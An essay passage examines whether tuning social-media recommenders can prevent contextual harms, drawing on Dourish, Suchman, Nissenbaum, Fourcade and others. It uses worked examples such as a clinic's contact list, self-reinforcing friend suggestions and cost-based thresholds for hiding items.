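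One of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's examples is a well-known study that paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and share their social media pictures. The researchers then trained a model to predict the questionnaire results from the colours in the pictures. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that clinicians treat a questionnaire as only one piece of evidence, alongside interviews, examinations and medical history. Adding more pictures to the training data would not supply a medical history.

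Another philosophical concern is that errors compound when one inference is based on another. Suppose a site infers from a user's messages that she has had a breakup, and from the breakup that she does not want to see her ex. If each step is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64 percent of the time.

These are good reasons to distrust a high accuracy score on its own, but they do not show that patterns in behaviour are useless for preventing harm. If people who say that a video upset them tend to have behaved in a similar way beforehand, a site could hold such videos back from others who behave like that, without diagnosing depression or being able to explain the pattern. To check what the pattern predicts, the site would first have to ask enough people whether they were upset. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves accept that AI has made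 inference much more powerful.

### Context as something people do

An engineer might respond to all this by adding the missing facts as new variables. The computer scientist Paul Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, argues that this response misunderstands what context is. Engineers at the time were building devices that sensed their surroundings, and they typically defined context as a list of features such as location, time and the people nearby. Dourish contrasts this *representational* view with an *interactional* view from sociology:

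| | Representational view | Interactional view |
|---|---|---|
| What context is | Information about the surroundings | A relation: one thing matters to another in some activity |
| Whether designers can define it in advance | Yes | No, its scope changes as people act |
| Whether it is the same each time | Yes, for a given type of activity | No, it belongs to the particular occasion |
| How it relates to the activity | The activity happens inside it | The activity produces it |

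Dourish argues that people settle what is relevant as they go along, so nobody can settle it for them beforehand. For example, when two people in a café discuss a novel, the author's coming visit to a local bookshop is part of the background to their talk, but the scorer of the winning goal in a 1953 cup final is not. The café is also background until one of them says that it is too public and they should go elsewhere. Their location then becomes the topic of conversation, even though it has not changed.

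Suppose a site's recommender has a "former partner" setting, which stops it from showing Priya pictures of Dev after their divorce. In May she makes a slideshow for their daughter's graduation and wants the family pictures back, so the engineers add a second variable, "on good terms". In June, Dev brings his new girlfriend to the graduation party, and Priya wants to see pictures of the ceremony but none of the party. Both variables were accurate when the engineers added them, but they were not enough because the meaning of a picture of Dev depended on what Priya was doing and what had just happened, and the next event could make another fact matter.

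The argument's premises are that people work out what is relevant during an activity and that designers have to choose their variables beforehand. If both are true, no list of variables can capture the context of every occasion. Dourish goes further and says that the project of bringing machines closer to human situations by encoding context "fails" because its assumptions about context do not hold in practice.

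Even if the project failed in that ambitious sense, it could still produce useful variables. A "former partner" variable would have spared Priya between the divorce and May. For some people, the meaning of a face hardly changes. The woman who wrote in The Daily Dot never wanted Facebook to suggest her rapist for any purpose, so a single reliable exclusion would have been enough.

Some of the assumptions that Dourish criticised are also less true of today's systems. X's model learns which past actions matter, so its predictions can change when a user's behaviour changes. But X's engineers still decide which kinds of action to include in the model's input, and that input does not include Priya's reason for looking up a picture.

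Dourish wants designers to help people create and change meanings for themselves. One of his examples is software that shows how secure a laptop's connections are, so that the user can judge whether they are secure enough for the task at hand. Another is a workspace where people arrange documents like cards on a table and the software detects the piles they form. He offers these as illustrations and does not report testing whether they work better. A photo service based on the same idea might let Priya put Dev's pictures in a pile that stays closed until she opens it. This new user control would still count as technical tuning, but it would protect her only after she had made the pile.

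### Plans, circumstances and repair

Dourish took much of this from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had studied people using a large photocopier with a computer-based "expert" to help them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The copier's designers assumed that people's actions follow from plans, so a machine could help by working out which plan a user was following. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis behind an influential 1987 book, Suchman (1985) argues that plans are vague by nature and that people rely on their immediate circumstances to decide what to do, which is what *situated action* means.

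Suchman contrasts two navigators. The European plots a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point towards his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks all human action is ultimately more like the Truk navigator's, even when people have made plans.

Her case against the machine can be put in four steps:

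1. The same behaviour can have indefinitely many meanings.
2. People use the circumstances to tell which meaning is the right one.
3. Nobody can write down all the circumstances that might matter.
4. A machine that has a description of the circumstances in place of the circumstances themselves will therefore misread some behaviour.

An exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel is the best evidence that such a list has no end. He asked students to write down a simple conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. As he demanded more clarity and precision, the task became more laborious. When he told them to write so that he could understand the conversation from their words alone, they gave up. Suchman argues that each clarification added something else that needed clarifying. Priya would have the same trouble with a form that asked her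 to state exactly when she wanted to see Dev.

Suchman also discusses an attempt to contain the problem by dividing everyday life into *scripts*, standard sequences of actions for situations such as a restaurant meal or a birthday party. Facebook's Year in Review resembled a script for the end of December, in which people look back on a good year and share the highlights. It had no branch for a year like Eric Meyer's. The engineers could have added one for deaths, but then they would have needed others for divorces, illnesses and estrangements.

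*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) describes Suchman's book as a challenge in principle to strong claims for artificial intelligence, rather than a complaint that computers lack power. If Suchman is right, a faster computer with a longer list has the same problem. But although Garfinkel's students failed to write a *complete* account of a conversation, it does not follow that a short account is useless, because people get by with incomplete accounts all the time.

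According to Suchman, people understand each other by noticing and repairing misunderstandings as they go. This bears on the defence of recommenders that friends misjudge things too. A friend may mention a widower's wife on the wrong evening, or invite a woman to a dinner without knowing that another guest used to beat her. If one such mistake proved that recommenders cannot work, it would prove the same of friends. Nguyen concedes that human judgement has biases, and none of these authors measured whether friends make fewer mistakes than software.

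The defence is a fair answer to a demand for perfection, but it doesn't address what happens after the mistake. The friend sees the widower's face, changes the subject and is more careful next time. Gillian Brockell corrected Facebook and still saw baby advertisements. A recommender can be tuned to respond better to corrections, as a tactful friend does, but this would not give it a friend's understanding or prevent the first painful item.

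### A clinic's contact list

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* concerns whether a recommender should have received information, or should pass it on. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters: the subject, whom the information is about; the sender; the recipient; the type of information; and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with a warrant".

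A hypothetical addiction clinic has two patients, Karim and Joan, who have never met. Rosa, the receptionist, keeps patients' numbers on the clinic's phone for appointment reminders. She installs a social network's app and taps "allow" at the prompt for access to her contacts. The site finds both patients' numbers in the same contact list and suggests Karim to Joan, much as Facebook seems to have done with the psychiatrist's patients, except that here neither patient has uploaded anything.

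| | Karim gives his number | Rosa uploads her contacts | The site suggests Karim to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Karim | Karim | Karim |
| Sender | Karim | The clinic | The site |
| Recipient | The clinic | The site | Joan |
| Type of information | A patient's phone number | The same number, without the word "patient" | His name and a hint of some connection with her |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for his care | With Rosa's permission but not his | Automatically, without his knowledge |

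The argument assumes that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, unless there is a good case for changing them. In healthcare, patients' details stay with the people who need them for the patients' care. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a patient tells a doctor about his health and confidentiality restricts what the doctor may pass on. Rosa's upload broke that norm by changing the recipient and the transmission principle, and the site's suggestion broke it again. Both flows were therefore improper on the face of it, even if Karim and Joan would have liked each other.

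Nissenbaum accepts that some new flows of information break old norms for good reasons. To judge a new flow, she considers the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values, and then the purposes of the setting. The site gains a possible connection and Joan may gain a friend, but Karim may lose control over who knows of his treatment. The clearest objection to the suggestion comes from the purposes of healthcare, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes that of others.

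Better predictions would not help here. Suppose the site finds that people whose numbers appear in the same clinic's phone accept each other's friend requests three times as often as other users do. A more accurate ranking would then put Karim higher on Joan's list. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about companies that infer a pregnancy from purchases. Being able to infer a fact does not entitle a company to it, just as the fact that fertiliser is harmless on its own does not justify making a bomb from it.

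A cruder change would work better. The site could stop using one person's contact list to link two other people. Facebook's early engineers are said to have followed a similar rule. This change would prevent the suggestion but not the upload, so the site would also have to refuse or delete the numbers.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to AI systems that remember earlier conversations, recommends a more selective remedy, in which these systems store the conditions under which they received a piece of information and enforce them later, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant. In the clinic's case, Karim's number would carry the label "appointment reminders only". This change would be purely technical and wouldn't require better inferences about Karim, but somebody would have to attach the label. If Rosa used her own phone, the site would receive the numbers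 of patients, cousins and plumbers in one list, with nothing to tell them apart. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that earlier formal versions of the theory assumed known settings, defined roles and explicit norms, which social networks generally lack.

Other critics think contextual integrity itself leaves too much out. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that the theory cannot explain violations involving fine-grained behaviour or inferred facts, and that its reliance on norms can justify harmful practices once people are used to them. The complaint about inferred facts is too strong, since Nissenbaum applies the theory to inferred pregnancies. She does admit that raw signals such as mouse clicks have no meaning by themselves and so fall outside the norms. A 14-second pause on a video is a similar signal, so the theory offers little basis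 for judging TikTok's feeds until somebody interprets such pauses as a sign of heartbreak. The theory need not justify harmful customs, because it favours existing norms only at the outset, and a norm that works against the purposes of its setting can lose that advantage. People may still disagree about those purposes, especially on a social network.

The five parameters can also miss a change of purpose. Suppose Karim himself gives the site his phone number to receive login codes, and the site uses it to choose his advertisements. If the company does this internally, no one else receives the number. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add *use* as a sixth parameter, and she is increasingly persuaded.

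Many contextual harms involve no improper flow of information. Facebook showed Eric Meyer, and only him, a photograph of his own daughter that he already had. This broke no obvious norm of confidentiality, but it hurt him badly. Under contextual integrity, Rosa's upload would be wrong even if the site never suggested anybody and no patient ever found out. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what Feinberg calls wrongs than what he calls harms.

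### When partial knowledge is enough

If the aim of tuning were to give software a complete account of what each recommendation means to each person, Dourish and Suchman would give good reasons to think it must fail, however much data a company collected. Preventing a particular harm takes less. Let *p* be the chance that an item will hurt the user, *H* how bad that would be, and *B* how much good the item would do otherwise. On average, showing it does more good than harm only if

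(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a frightening friend suggestion is 99 times as bad as a welcome one is good. The site should then hide any suggestion with more than a 1 percent chance of frightening somebody. If 5 percent of the suggestions that depend on a third person's contact list frighten somebody, a rule that hides them all is justified, even though the other 95 percent would have done no harm. The site can apply this rule without understanding anybody's situation.

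By the same calculation, old photographs are harder to judge. Jeremy, who cried over the picture of his father on a hunting trip, valued it highly. If such a picture does as much good when welcome as harm when unwelcome, the site should show it unless the chance of harm exceeds 50 percent. A rough cue such as "this person has died" may be far too weak to establish whether it does, and the knowledge needed is often the kind that, as Nguyen argues, pooled data leave out. If Nguyen is right, tuning will be incomplete, and more so for memories than for friend suggestions.

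Contextual integrity implies that tuning a recommender to predict better could not make it proper to suggest Karim to Joan based on the clinic's contacts. Withholding those contacts from the recommender is also a form of tuning, and it would work. In the other cases, a site needs values for *B* and *H*. Its logs do not contain them, so the company has to choose them, and a company that profits from new connections has a reason to set *B* too high.

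## Arguments about classification and ranking as a form of social order

Some sociologists and media scholars argue that recommenders change the relationships they measure, so a site could predict its users' behaviour very well and still treat them badly. Weighing a welcome suggestion against a frightening one assumes that the friendship or fear exists before the site measures it, which these scholars dispute.

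These arguments contain three objections that are easily confused. A system may misread people, for example by treating an old marriage as a current interest. It may shape people by changing whom they know or what they want. It may also rule people without giving them a say, because a company alone decides what counts as a good match. Better prediction addresses only the first objection and can strengthen the other two.

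### How a friend suggestion can make itself come true

Suppose a site can suggest one of two people to Ada. She shares five contacts with Bo and four with Cy, but she is equally likely to befriend either. Her chance of befriending each man within a month is 2 percent if the site does not suggest him and 12 percent if it does. Another 9,999 users are in the same position, each with their own Bo and Cy.

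1. The software ranks Bo above Cy because of the extra shared contact, so all 10,000 users see their Bo and none see their Cy.
2. After a month, 1,200 users have befriended their Bo and 200 have befriended their Cy.
3. The site trains its model on these results. In the log, pairs with five shared contacts are six times as likely to connect as pairs with four, so the model gives the fifth contact a lot of weight.
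4. The new ties become shared contacts themselves. If Ada and Bo each have 100 friends, five of them in common, Ada gains a shared contact with Bo's 95 other friends, and Bo gains one with hers. Scores rise for 190 pairs who are not yet connected.
5. The software makes its next suggestions from the new log and the new network, so Bo's friends move up Ada's list and Cy moves down.

The model's forecasts are now correct. As long as the site suggests only the Bos, 12 percent of them will connect and 2 percent of the Cys will, so an engineer who compared forecasts with results would find nothing wrong. But the suggestions caused the entire difference. If the site had shown everyone their Cy instead, the log would have shown a higher connection rate for four shared contacts than for five.

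These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can measure the real effect. Facebook's engineers credited People You May Know with a significant share of new friendships, but some of those people would have found each other anyway. *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) cites a study of Twitter users who recommended accounts to their followers under the hashtag #followfriday. A recommendation made people two or three times as likely to gain a follower. But these recommendations came from people, so the study does not show how strongly software influences ties.

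Engineers can use a random test to correct the false lesson about shared contacts. If they showed Cy to some users and nobody to others, they would learn that both men have the same 2 and 12 percent chances. The company would also learn how much its suggestions change behaviour, which is useful if it wants more ties.

A test of this kind measures one month's suggestions. The sociologist David Beer describes a *recursive society*, in which repeated loops of data processing have already shaped the relations that researchers want to understand. No test could show who Ada's friends would have been after ten years without suggestions.

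### Similarity as a reason to connect people

Sociologists call people's tendency to associate with others like themselves *homophily*. Fourcade and Johns argue that recommenders profit from this tendency, because people respond more predictably to suggestions of similar people, and that the suggestions then reinforce it by reducing encounters with anyone who seems strange. They cite a 2020 report that, starting from a given account, TikTok tended to recommend others with similar profile pictures, even in terms of race.

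In *Discriminating Data* (2021), the digital media scholar Wendy Chun questions the assumption that similar people belong together. Chun traces the term "homophily" to the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, who coined it in 1954 for friendship between similar people, along with "heterophily" for friendship between unlike people. They treated both as patterns to explain. Chun argues that later network scientists took homophily as the natural starting point and largely forgot heterophily. A town may be segregated because of past housing policy, but a model that treats similarity as a preference makes the segregation look like the residents' free choice.

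Counting shared contacts can deepen such a division even if the software has no data about it. Take a town with 1,000 people on each side of a railway line. Everyone has 100 friends, 80 from their own side and 20 from the other, and friendships are otherwise random. Two people from the same side then share, on average,

(80 × 80 + 20 × 20) / 1,000 = 6.8 contacts,

and two people from opposite sides share

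(80 × 20 + 20 × 80) / 1,000 = 3.2 contacts.

If the site suggests only people who share at least seven contacts with the user, more than 90% of suggestions will come from the user's own side, compared with 80% of the user's existing friends. Each suggestion the user accepts from that side makes the next suggestions more one-sided.

Similarity can also be a bad reason to connect two people. A survivor and the man who attacked her may share a home town, a school and a dozen friends.

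Homophily is a design choice, and some designers have built features that work differently. Fourcade and Johns describe three features of the Chinese app WeChat (Shake, Drift Bottle and People Nearby) that connect users with strangers more or less at random. In one study, users reported talking to strangers in ways they normally would not. Such features might bring the two sides of the town together, but People Nearby could be dangerous for a woman hiding from someone in the next street. A change that reduces segregation may therefore fail to reduce contextual harm, or may make it worse.

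### How people adapt to what software measures

Fourcade and Johns use the term *social learning* for how people pick up habits, roles and expectations from the world around them. They place friend suggestions within a wider loop on social media, in which people learn partly from rankings that software makes and the software learns from what people do next.

Snapchat ranks each user's relationships, mainly by how often the two people interact online, and shows users the ranking as it changes. Suppose Zoe sees her oldest friend, whom she telephones every Sunday, slip from first place to fifth. She starts sending him a picture every morning to restore his position. Snapchat then records a closer friendship, though the only change is that Zoe now contacts him in a way Snapchat can count.

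In *If...Then* (2018), the media scholar Taina Bucher calls this kind of influence *programmed sociality*, meaning the way a platform's software and business model shape how people form and keep connections. Facebook, for instance, made friendship a request that the other person must accept, and gave users an "unfriend" button to end it. Several of Pinter and colleagues' interviewees did not want to press that button, because neither staying friends nor unfriending matched their feelings about a former partner. The software's categories had turned a gradual change in a relationship into a single decision made at a particular moment.

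People cannot easily leave this loop by staying away. Fourcade and Johns quote Bucher's observation that a week without a device produces more data points, because algorithms can use absence as information. Nyla sometimes stayed away from her phone for days to avoid seeing her abuser's face, and Facebook's systems may have treated her as a user whose interest was fading and who needed more notifications.

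Measurement can itself create ambiguity. When Facebook introduced the Like button in 2009, the company wanted to turn feedback "from a verbal form to something that could be counted", according to a passage quoted by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen in *Every Relevant Detail* (2025). Friends who previously had to write "congratulations" or "I'm so sorry" could now click the same button to mean either. If likes put the photograph of Eric Meyer's daughter into his Year in Review, the button had helped to remove the information that would have let the software distinguish condolences from congratulations.

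Fourcade and Johns sum up the argument with a phrase from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, calling machine learning an "engine, not a camera". On this view, machine learning changes the world it represents, so people can object to its effects on them as well as to its inaccuracies.

They also worry that a single new event has little effect in machine learning, which builds up meaning from large amounts of earlier data, a process they call *accretion*. If a couple exchange 4,000 messages in ten years and then none for a fortnight, a model may classify the silence as a holiday. Engineers could give recent behaviour more weight, but the model would then misclassify some holidays as divorces.

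### Ranking as a way to organise and justify

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy extend this argument to credit, insurance, work and citizenship. They argue that measurement and ranking increasingly organise social life and justify the result. *Ordinal* judgements rank people from more to less, whereas *nominal* judgements sort them into kinds. Governments and businesses have long made both, but Fourcade and Healy think that the amount of behavioural data now available, and the speed with which organisations share and use it, have produced a different kind of society.

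Viljoen singles out one of Fourcade and Healy's examples, TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for online Xbox games. TrueSkill updates players' ratings after each game, puts the best players on a leaderboard and matches everyone with opponents of similar ability. It suits games because their rules define winning. Fourcade and Healy see a tendency to apply such methods to parts of life where people haven't agreed on such rules. Friendship is one of them, so Meta had to define success itself, and its friend suggestions predict whether people will send and accept requests.

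Such rankings can seem deserved because they come from people's own recorded behaviour. *Recovering critique in an age of datafication* (Couldry, 2020) draws on an earlier article by Fourcade and Healy about lending in the United States. Some programmes had offered poor people better terms because they were poor, but this approach largely gave way to the idea that terms should depend only on a person's credit history. A low score can then be partly self-fulfilling, because a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whether past repayment should count for more than need, a question on which borrowers had no vote.

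In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare machine learning to a bureaucracy, because it classifies, and to a market, because it allocates things and adjusts as it goes. A friend suggestion, for example, classifies two strangers as likely acquaintances and allocates some of each person's attention to the other.

The comparison with credit is limited because many contextual harms come from a high rank. A low credit score costs people money, and most of *The Ordinal Society* concerns losses of that sort. Meyer's photograph and the Daily Dot writer's attacker were both ranked too high, and neither Meyer nor the writer would have gained from a better score.

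### Whose interpretation counts

Couldry is mainly concerned with how societies come to know themselves. He uses *datafication* to mean the conversion of social life into data that organisations can extract and act on. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, researchers used surveys and interviews, in which people described their circumstances, to develop the idea that poverty has social causes. Companies now rely far more on traces that machines collect automatically. Couldry fears that people will eventually stop expecting knowledge of society to rest on how human beings interpret the world. He thinks this matters because the purpose of such knowledge is to understand social life in light of human goals.

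On this view, Facebook lacked a fact about the psychiatrist's patients, and it also let its software act on a link between strangers without consulting anyone who could have said what the link meant. A better model that learned on its own to avoid such links would have made the patients safer, but they would still have had no part in deciding what the company could conclude from a phone number.

Couldry claims that automated data collection takes priority over human judgement. Meta's survey of Reels viewers fits this claim better than the stronger one that automated collection has replaced human judgement altogether. Meta wrote the question and a model predicted most of the answers, but the survey is some evidence against full replacement because Meta still asked some viewers for their opinions.

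Human interpretation also remains part of building the systems. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, an essay about the makers of music recommenders, reports that they often attribute their systems' success to their own sensitivity to music, and finds human decisions behind each algorithmic decision. This changes Couldry's complaint more than it refutes it, because automation may still replace the listener's account of a song with an engineer's idea of what listening means.

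This kind of social order can emerge without anyone planning it. In *The Social Construction of Reality*, Couldry draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who compared social life to a dance or a card game, in which a pattern emerges from how the participants respond to one another. For example, a user wants to find an old classmate, an engineer wants users to accept more connection requests, and an advertiser wants sales. Together they may produce a system that none of them intended, although companies can promote it deliberately once they see its advantages.

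Couldry also distinguishes degrees of consent. A runner may freely choose a fitness tracker, whereas an employee may have to use one to get health insurance through work. Social media users may accept tracking because everyone they need to reach is on the site, and Couldry calls this submission "barely voluntary". He adds that this social order is unfinished and that people can still resist it.

### What the critics find missing

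These works are mostly theoretical and illustrate their claims more often than they test them. Chorev (2025), in *The digitalizing process*, admires *The Ordinal Society* but wants to know more about how employment conditions and workplaces affect the practices of the people who write the code. This matters for recommenders because a team whose bonuses depend on new friendships might build a different system from the same data than a team held responsible for complaints. Meta's decision to delay private accounts for teenagers shows how much an internal choice can matter, but evidence from one company's leaked documents doesn't establish how most teams decide.

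Chorev also questions *eigencapital*, Fourcade and Healy's term for the value of a person's standing across many digital systems. She asks why a university and a credit card company would want the same measure of someone. Fourcade and Healy reply that they do not predict one score for everything. They compare eigencapital to cultural capital, the advantages of education and taste, which no single diploma could capture.

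Greta Krippner, another contributor to the same symposium, finds the argument somewhat "totalizing". Insurers have advertised prices based on how each customer brakes or sleeps, yet they still set most prices by groups such as age, gender and marital status. Fourcade and Healy answer that measurement has become organisations' first and most legitimate choice, without necessarily displacing everything else. This claim is easier to defend but harder to prove wrong. Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra asks where the ordinal society exists. Mexicans and Brazilians use Facebook more per head than Americans do, but it is unclear whether scores affect their lives as much.

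Viljoen notes that Fourcade and Healy never argue directly for their book's two central claims, that computers rank people and that they do so in a way that departs from earlier societies, though the book largely persuades her. She is more troubled that they do not explain exactly what is wrong with an ordinal society. The problem could be inequality, but some inequalities are not unjust, since nobody has a right to be as romantically desired as everyone else. It could instead be the loss of chance and mess, but critics who regret that loss may be nostalgic for a past that was unfair in its own ways. A remedy for one of these problems might not address the other.

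According to Bonnamy, in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*, the book argues that adjusting algorithms cannot overcome the structural inequalities behind people's scores. This is plausible for credit, where a fairer formula would leave borrowers' incomes unchanged. But adjustment could still help with contextual harms. For example, a site could stop suggesting a woman's attacker to her without first reducing those inequalities.

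In *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) makes a narrower criticism of prediction, aimed at social scientists, that machine learning finds correlations and people then read causes into them. He also lists the instability of social categories among the limits on what can be learned from such models. Both points apply to Ada and Bo, because their shared contacts looked like a cause of friendship and what counted as a "friend" depended on the site.

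### Recommendations and the authentic self

The philosopher Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a clearer account of when an influence is bad for the person it affects. The account is based on two parts of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One is acting on desires one endorses. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished *first-order desires*, such as wanting a cigarette, from *second-order desires*, such as wanting not to want one. The other part is understanding oneself well enough to know which desires to endorse. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents but would rather be a painter, and who has to recognise this before she can act on it.

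Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from clicks and viewing time, which reveal little about what people want to want. Jasmine Barnett may have kept watching breakup videos while wishing they no longer held her attention. As evidence that such conflicts are common, Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their screen time and were still using them in the final weeks. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people want to use their phones less, but it does not show which recommendations they would reject.

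Unlike the other critics, Brown also thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". Friends and relatives help people see themselves, and Brown thinks a recommender can add something they have missed.

Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects to letting an algorithm settle what is in one's own mind. Doyle's example is an Amazon wristband that inferred its wearer's mood from her voice. It would be odd to say "I'm angry" only because the band had reported it. Brown agrees that nobody should defer in this way, but replies that House did not, since the recommendations prompted a question and House worked out the answer.

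People may act on a mistaken belief about why a recommender showed them something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and starts to avoid her relatives. The software was actually responding to her neighbourhood. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed these posts would not help, because she needs to know whether "like you" means similar behaviour or a nearby address. Brown therefore wants recommenders to be explainable as well as controllable, but concedes that engineers cannot yet explain the most complex ones well.

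Giving users more control can limit what they discover. If Spotify had played only what House requested, she would probably never have heard the playlist. Brown suggests that a site could point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants more. House might have welcomed such a question as an aid to self-understanding. But a message pointing out an interest in LGBTQ+ videos would be a contextual harm to a teenager whose hostile father can see the screen, because it could put them in danger.

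Fourcade and Johns worry that users come to look for themselves in the data, and House arguably did so. Brown's test is still useful against the broader critique, because an influence that a person would endorse, knowing how it came about, seems different from one she would resent. However, the recommendations may have shaped the values by which she judges them, which weakens the test. Parents and friends also shape the values by which she judges their advice, but they seldom have a commercial motive for it, such as advertising revenue.

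### What tuning could do about each objection

Tuning can reduce misreading through random tests, questions about what people meant and more ways to respond than a Like, but this often requires collecting more data. Fourcade and Healy note that when Facebook let users choose among several emotional reactions, the company learned more about the post and the person from each choice. A sad face on the photograph of Meyer's daughter would have helped the software avoid featuring it, but would also have given Facebook a record of who was grieving.

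Every setting shapes people to some extent. If a site suggested nobody, users would meet people mostly through the friends they already had, and the town divided by the railway line would stay divided. Engineers can still choose among influences. For example, they could reward suggestions that people value a year later instead of those they accept today. Suppose users accept 12 percent of one kind of suggestion but value only 4 percent after a year, and accept 8 percent of another kind and value 6 percent after a year. Counting acceptances would favour the first kind, while counting lasting value would favour the second. Neither measure shows what happened to the friendships that the suggestions crowded out, so somebody still has to decide which influences are worth having.

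The objection that people are ruled without a say is the hardest to meet with engineering, because it concerns who decides how the ranking works. User controls offer choices, but the company decides which choices to offer and can change them. Brown discusses a more ambitious proposal by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for *middleware*, which would let users plug in a ranking service from another organisation, such as a coalition of universities. This is technically a change of filter, but it would move some of the power out of the company. The company would have to give outsiders access, which it may do only if a law requires it. Viljoen thinks the state may be the only institution large enough to counterbalance these firms. A right to refuse profiling already gives some individuals a small veto.

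Giving users a say would not protect everyone either. If 1,000 users voted on whether a site should match people through uploaded phone contacts, 950 might vote yes because they enjoy finding old friends. The 50 who were outvoted might include a psychiatrist's patients and a woman in hiding. They would need a limit that the majority could not vote away, such as a ban on using one person's contacts to introduce two others.

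## What can and cannot be inferred from behaviour

A ban on using one person's contacts to suggest two others to each other would protect the psychiatrist's patients without anyone having to identify them. A more selective rule, which hid a suggestion only from people it would hurt, would have to identify those people from their records. Better engineering can make such a rule more accurate, but only up to a limit.

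### Users with identical records

Suppose everything a site has recorded that it could use to judge a suggestion is the same for two users, but the suggestion would harm only one of them. A rule based only on that record will either show the suggestion to both users or hide it from both. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because both users would then have the same chance of seeing the suggestion.

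Harm (*y*) is *identifiable* from the record (*x*) if any two cases with the same *x* also have the same *y*. Otherwise, no amount of computing power can recover *y* from *x* in every case. Suppose 1,000 people have the same record as the two men who replayed the motorcycle crash, and another crash video would harm 30 of them. The site can show it to everyone and harm 30 people, or hide it from everyone and deprive 970 people of a video they would like. To do better, it needs new information. If it asks all 1,000 whether they want such videos, and 25 of the 30 say no, their records now differ from those of the people who said yes. The site can then protect most of the people at risk by using the answer to one question, even if Dourish was right to doubt that any list of facts could capture a whole context.

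A site can sometimes estimate the rate of harm even when it cannot identify the individual cases. If the site asked a random sample of the 1,000 people, it could learn that about 3 percent would be harmed, but it would not know which of the people it hadn't asked were at risk.

Real records contain thousands of entries, so two of them are almost never identical, but the differences may have nothing to do with the harm. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) therefore uses a looser definition, in which a group of cases is *indistinguishable* to a class of models if every model's predictions are only weakly related to the outcome within the group. This suggests a way to find out what a failing recommender lacks, which is to test whether a person can predict who in such a group will be upset. If the person can, and the class includes every possible function of the data, the person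 must have information that is missing from the data. If the class includes only the models a company can build today, the person may just be reading the same data better, and a larger model might do as well.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Records usually separate harmful suggestions from harmless ones only partly. A hypothetical site makes 1,000,000 friend suggestions, 1,000 of which would show someone a person who once abused them. A detector catches 60 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 999,000.

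| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past abuse | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| No past abuse | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,580 | 979,420 | 1,000,000 |

Only 600 of the 20,580 flags are right, a precision of about 2.9 percent, mostly because abuse is rare among the suggestions. On a test set in which half of the suggestions involved abuse, about 97 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting a probability from one mix of cases to another, provided that only the mix has changed.

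The detector may be worth keeping despite the 2.9 percent figure. Suppose a harmless suggestion does 1 unit of good and suggesting an abuser does 100 units of harm. Hiding all 20,580 suggestions would then prevent 60,000 units of harm and give up 19,980 units of good. Hiding them is worthwhile as long as suggesting an abuser does more than 33.3 times as much harm as a harmless suggestion does good.

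Suppose the numbers are the same but the items are old photographs, and a wanted photograph does as much good as an unwanted one does harm. Hiding the flagged photographs would spare 600 people some pain, but it would also hide 19,980 photographs that other people wanted to see. The interviews with people who valued painful memories suggest that such losses could be serious. In this case the site should ignore the detector's flags, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

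In both cases the detector misses 400 harmful items, which are mixed in with 979,020 harmless ones. If nothing in the records distinguishes them, the site could catch the harmful items only by hiding the harmless ones too. That would be worthwhile only if each harmful item did more than 2,400 times as much harm as a harmless item does good.

The site would also struggle to calculate the 60 percent. To know that it had missed 400 cases, it would have to learn about abuse that victims may never have reported to anyone. Counting complaints would make the detector look better than it is if the people it missed were the least likely to complain.

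### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each item a probability of harm rather than a flag, so engineers must choose the probability above which the site hides it. Elkan's general rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. For a recommender, this gives the same cut-off as the earlier comparison of harm and benefit. The site should hide an item when its probability of harm is above *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *H* is the harm it does if unwelcome and *B* the benefit it brings if welcome. The flagged items have a 2.9 percent probability of harm, which is above the cut-off of about 1 percent for the friend suggestions but far below the 50 percent cut-off for the photographs.

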